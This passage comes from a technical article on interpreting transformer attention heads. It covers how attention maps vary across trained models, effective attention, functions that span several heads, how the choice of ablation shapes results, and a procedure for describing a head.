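Trained models vary almost as much as the theory allows. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time. For 40 random initialisations, they compared the second-layer attention maps on one test string by adding up the squared differences between each pair. The average was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for maps made of random numbers. Most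 of the maps did not show a stack-like pattern. Models that were forced to spread attention evenly chose the right bracket more than 99 percent of the time.

The degree of cancellation between the contributions of matched brackets was a better guide to performance on long strings. Models with more complete cancellation did better on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. When Wen and colleagues penalized models during training for changing their predictions after matched brackets were inserted at the front of a string, the models improved on these long strings.

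Attention maps can still be useful despite these results. When the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple design, the variation between maps fell to 0.24, so knowing the rest of the model narrows the possibilities. They accept that readable maps can emerge, and their criticism applies to methods that examine one component in isolation.

### What the output says about the weights

The map also does not determine what each token contributes, even for a single head and a single text. Suppose a head has one dimension and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give an output of 1. Brunner and colleagues prove that different weights can usually give the same output when the number of tokens exceeds the head's number of dimensions by more than one. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so in a text of 128 tokens many different sets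 of weights would produce the same output.

They propose a corrected measure called effective attention. Some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, and these changes form what mathematicians call the null space of the value vectors. Effective attention removes the part of the weights that lies in it:

```
effective weights = weights − (projection of the weights onto the null space)
```

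If BOS has a value of zero, its effective weight is zero, because changing its attention weight while holding the others fixed doesn't change the output. If the two content tokens in the example above have values that point in different directions, their effective weights are 0.675 and 0.225 in prompt A, and 0.0375 and 0.0125 in prompt B. Like rescaling, using effective weights removes BOS from the map, but it still shows that the head was nearly off in prompt B.

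Brunner and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues. The peaks in attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and to punctuation in layers 10 to 12 both disappeared. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short value vectors. But the conclusion that the [SEP] peak is "irrelevant to the computation" is too strong, because any weight that [SEP] loses in the real model goes to other tokens.

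Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore proposes a different projection, which gives the same output and keeps the sum at one. For prompts A and B, this version removes nothing and BOS keeps its weights of 0.10 and 0.95, because any change in the weights would alter the output or the total. Both versions are valid. Brunner and colleagues' measure shows what the head read, while the other still shows how much of its attention went to the default.

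A head also can't produce every alternative set of weights that the algebra allows, since its weights have to come from its queries and keys. The definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head could have computed. A rule that has to hold across thousands of texts with one set of matrices leaves fewer possible alternatives than a single output does. Non-uniqueness is therefore a good argument against treating weights as contributions, but a weaker one against testing a rule on many texts.

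### Functions that span several heads

Describing a head by a single rule assumes that the head does one thing and does it alone. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles, though the figure depends on which roles one counts as unrelated. For example, one head in Haiku 3.5 may copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, and such a head could appear to have many roles.

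The reverse problem occurs when one function is spread over many heads. Suppose two heads have the same OV circuit and attend to the same two tokens, the first with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second with 0.1 and 0.9. Together they write the sum of the two tokens' outputs. If each head instead split its attention evenly, they would write the same sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so the training loss does not directly favor either arrangement.

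*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, examined this in transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known. The sequences had several independent hidden factors that the model had to track. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor and others worked on several at once. How the heads divided the work depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training. A head could look meaningless on its own even though the heads together carried out the predicted computation precisely.

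Jermyn and colleagues found similar evidence in language models. They trained two replacements for an attention layer, first one that let each feature draw on any mixture of heads, then one that tied each feature to a single head. To match the first's accuracy, the second usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of those features connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into simple parts that add up to the original, and use these parts rather than heads as the unit of analysis. On any given text, the model should need only a few parts, and its output should change little when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible. Almost all the query and key parts they found in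 the model's second attention layer span several heads.

One query part in that layer is active at 97 percent of tokens. In several heads, it interacts with a key part that is active at nearly every token, and together they direct attention to recent positions. Removing the query part sharply reduced that attention in all of these heads. The query part also interacts with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and words such as "the". This pair directs attention to earlier delimiters, at short range in some heads and long range in others. Since the query part is almost always active, the preference for delimiters depends very little on the current token. We would expect this if delimiters were a default target, but the heads may also read information from them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

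A description can assign the match to a group of heads, but it has to give the default and the threshold for each head separately, because content competes with BOS within each head's own softmax. A part shared by two heads can raise a token's score by the same amount in both, and the token may still get most of the attention in one head and less than BOS in the other.

### Ablations can change the default

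Ablation, which removes part of a model to see how its behavior changes, often shows whether a head matters. But the result depends on what replaces the removed output. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts.

Suppose a head is active at 10 percent of positions and adds a message of length 2 there. One version of the head writes nothing at the other positions. A second version also writes a constant vector of length 5 at every position, perpendicular to the message, and later layers have learned to subtract it. The table shows how far each ablation moves the head's output from its normal value, assuming the message is always the same.

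| Output when idle | Zero ablation, idle | Zero ablation, active | Mean ablation, idle | Mean ablation, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| A constant of length 5 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If a head writes nothing when idle, zero ablation removes exactly the information it carries. If it writes a constant vector when idle, zero ablation causes a large disturbance even at positions where the head carries no information, which could make an idle head look essential. Mean ablation avoids this but adds a little of the head's message at every position. If zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, the head probably supplies a constant that the rest of the model relies on.

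In Zsámboki and colleagues' counting models, many heads push strongly towards one answer whatever the input, and these pushes balance only when the heads are combined. For about half of the heads, a classifier newly fitted to the head's output could give the correct answer with over 98 percent accuracy. But when the researchers kept one head at a time, zeroed the others and used the model's own final layer, 15 of the 16 heads scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, would have kept the average push of the missing heads.

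The choice of ablation also affects scores that use it as a baseline. Kissane and colleagues measure how much of a layer's usefulness their sparse autoencoders preserve, with zero ablation as the 0 percent mark. Suppose a model's normal error is 3.0, the error with the autoencoder is 3.2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 4.0. The autoencoder then scores 80 percent. If mean ablation raised the error only to 3.5, using it as the baseline would lower the same autoencoder's score to 60 percent.

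A third option is to use the output from a different text. Ahmad and colleagues replace removed directions with values from a slightly altered prompt, which keeps the replacement close to what later layers normally receive. In the query and key matrices, however, they delete the directions without replacing them. If a deleted direction helps give the first token its high score, the head attends less to that default target, and the content tokens gain weight without matching any better.

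Deleting BOS from the prompt has a stronger version of the same effect. In prompt B, the head would write 20 times as much content, and the 75 and 25 percent produced by rescaling would become its actual attention weights. Models such as Llama and Mistral differ in how far another token takes over as the default when BOS is missing, so results from prompts without BOS may not hold for normal use. Blocking attention to BOS in one head at a time leaves the other heads' defaults in place.

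Other heads can also hide the effect of an ablation. In the Aunt Sally experiment, heads in later layers seemed to compensate when the chosen heads stopped attending to the name. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. So a head that appears unnecessary may have a substitute, and removing both would show this.

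### A procedure for describing a head

A description of a head needs five entries to cover what it does with and without a match. The table shows how to find each entry and uses the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B as an example, with the scores and value vectors that Barbero and colleagues measured.

| Entry | How to find it | Apostrophe head |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Change the query, the attended token and the words that may have written to it. Explain the score by features where possible. | An apostrophe directly before the query, with a score of about 7 |
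| Default | Replace the matching tokens with others, keep BOS in the prompt, and see where the weight goes. | BOS |
| Threshold | Weaken the match step by step and lengthen the text. Record the total weight on content for several kinds of query. | The BOS score of about 2, in short texts |
| Several matches | Include two equally good matches, then swap their order and distance. | Cannot occur, because only one token is directly before the query |
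| Output | Compare the value vectors of the match and the default. Move the attention to the default, and compare the effect with zero and mean ablation. | A long vector from the apostrophe and a short one from BOS; effect on predictions unknown |

Moving a head's attention to the default token, as researchers did with head 1.4, shows the effect of the match more directly than deleting the head's whole output, because it preserves whatever constant the head normally adds when idle. If the effect is small, the test is worth repeating on neighbouring heads together, in case they share the function.

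The last step is to test the description on ordinary text that wasn't used to develop it. The description should predict both the total weight on content tokens at each position and how those tokens share it. The report should also give the percentage of positions that fit none of the entries. If the predicted shares are right but the total is wrong, the error is in the default or the threshold, and more examples of matching tokens won't fix it.
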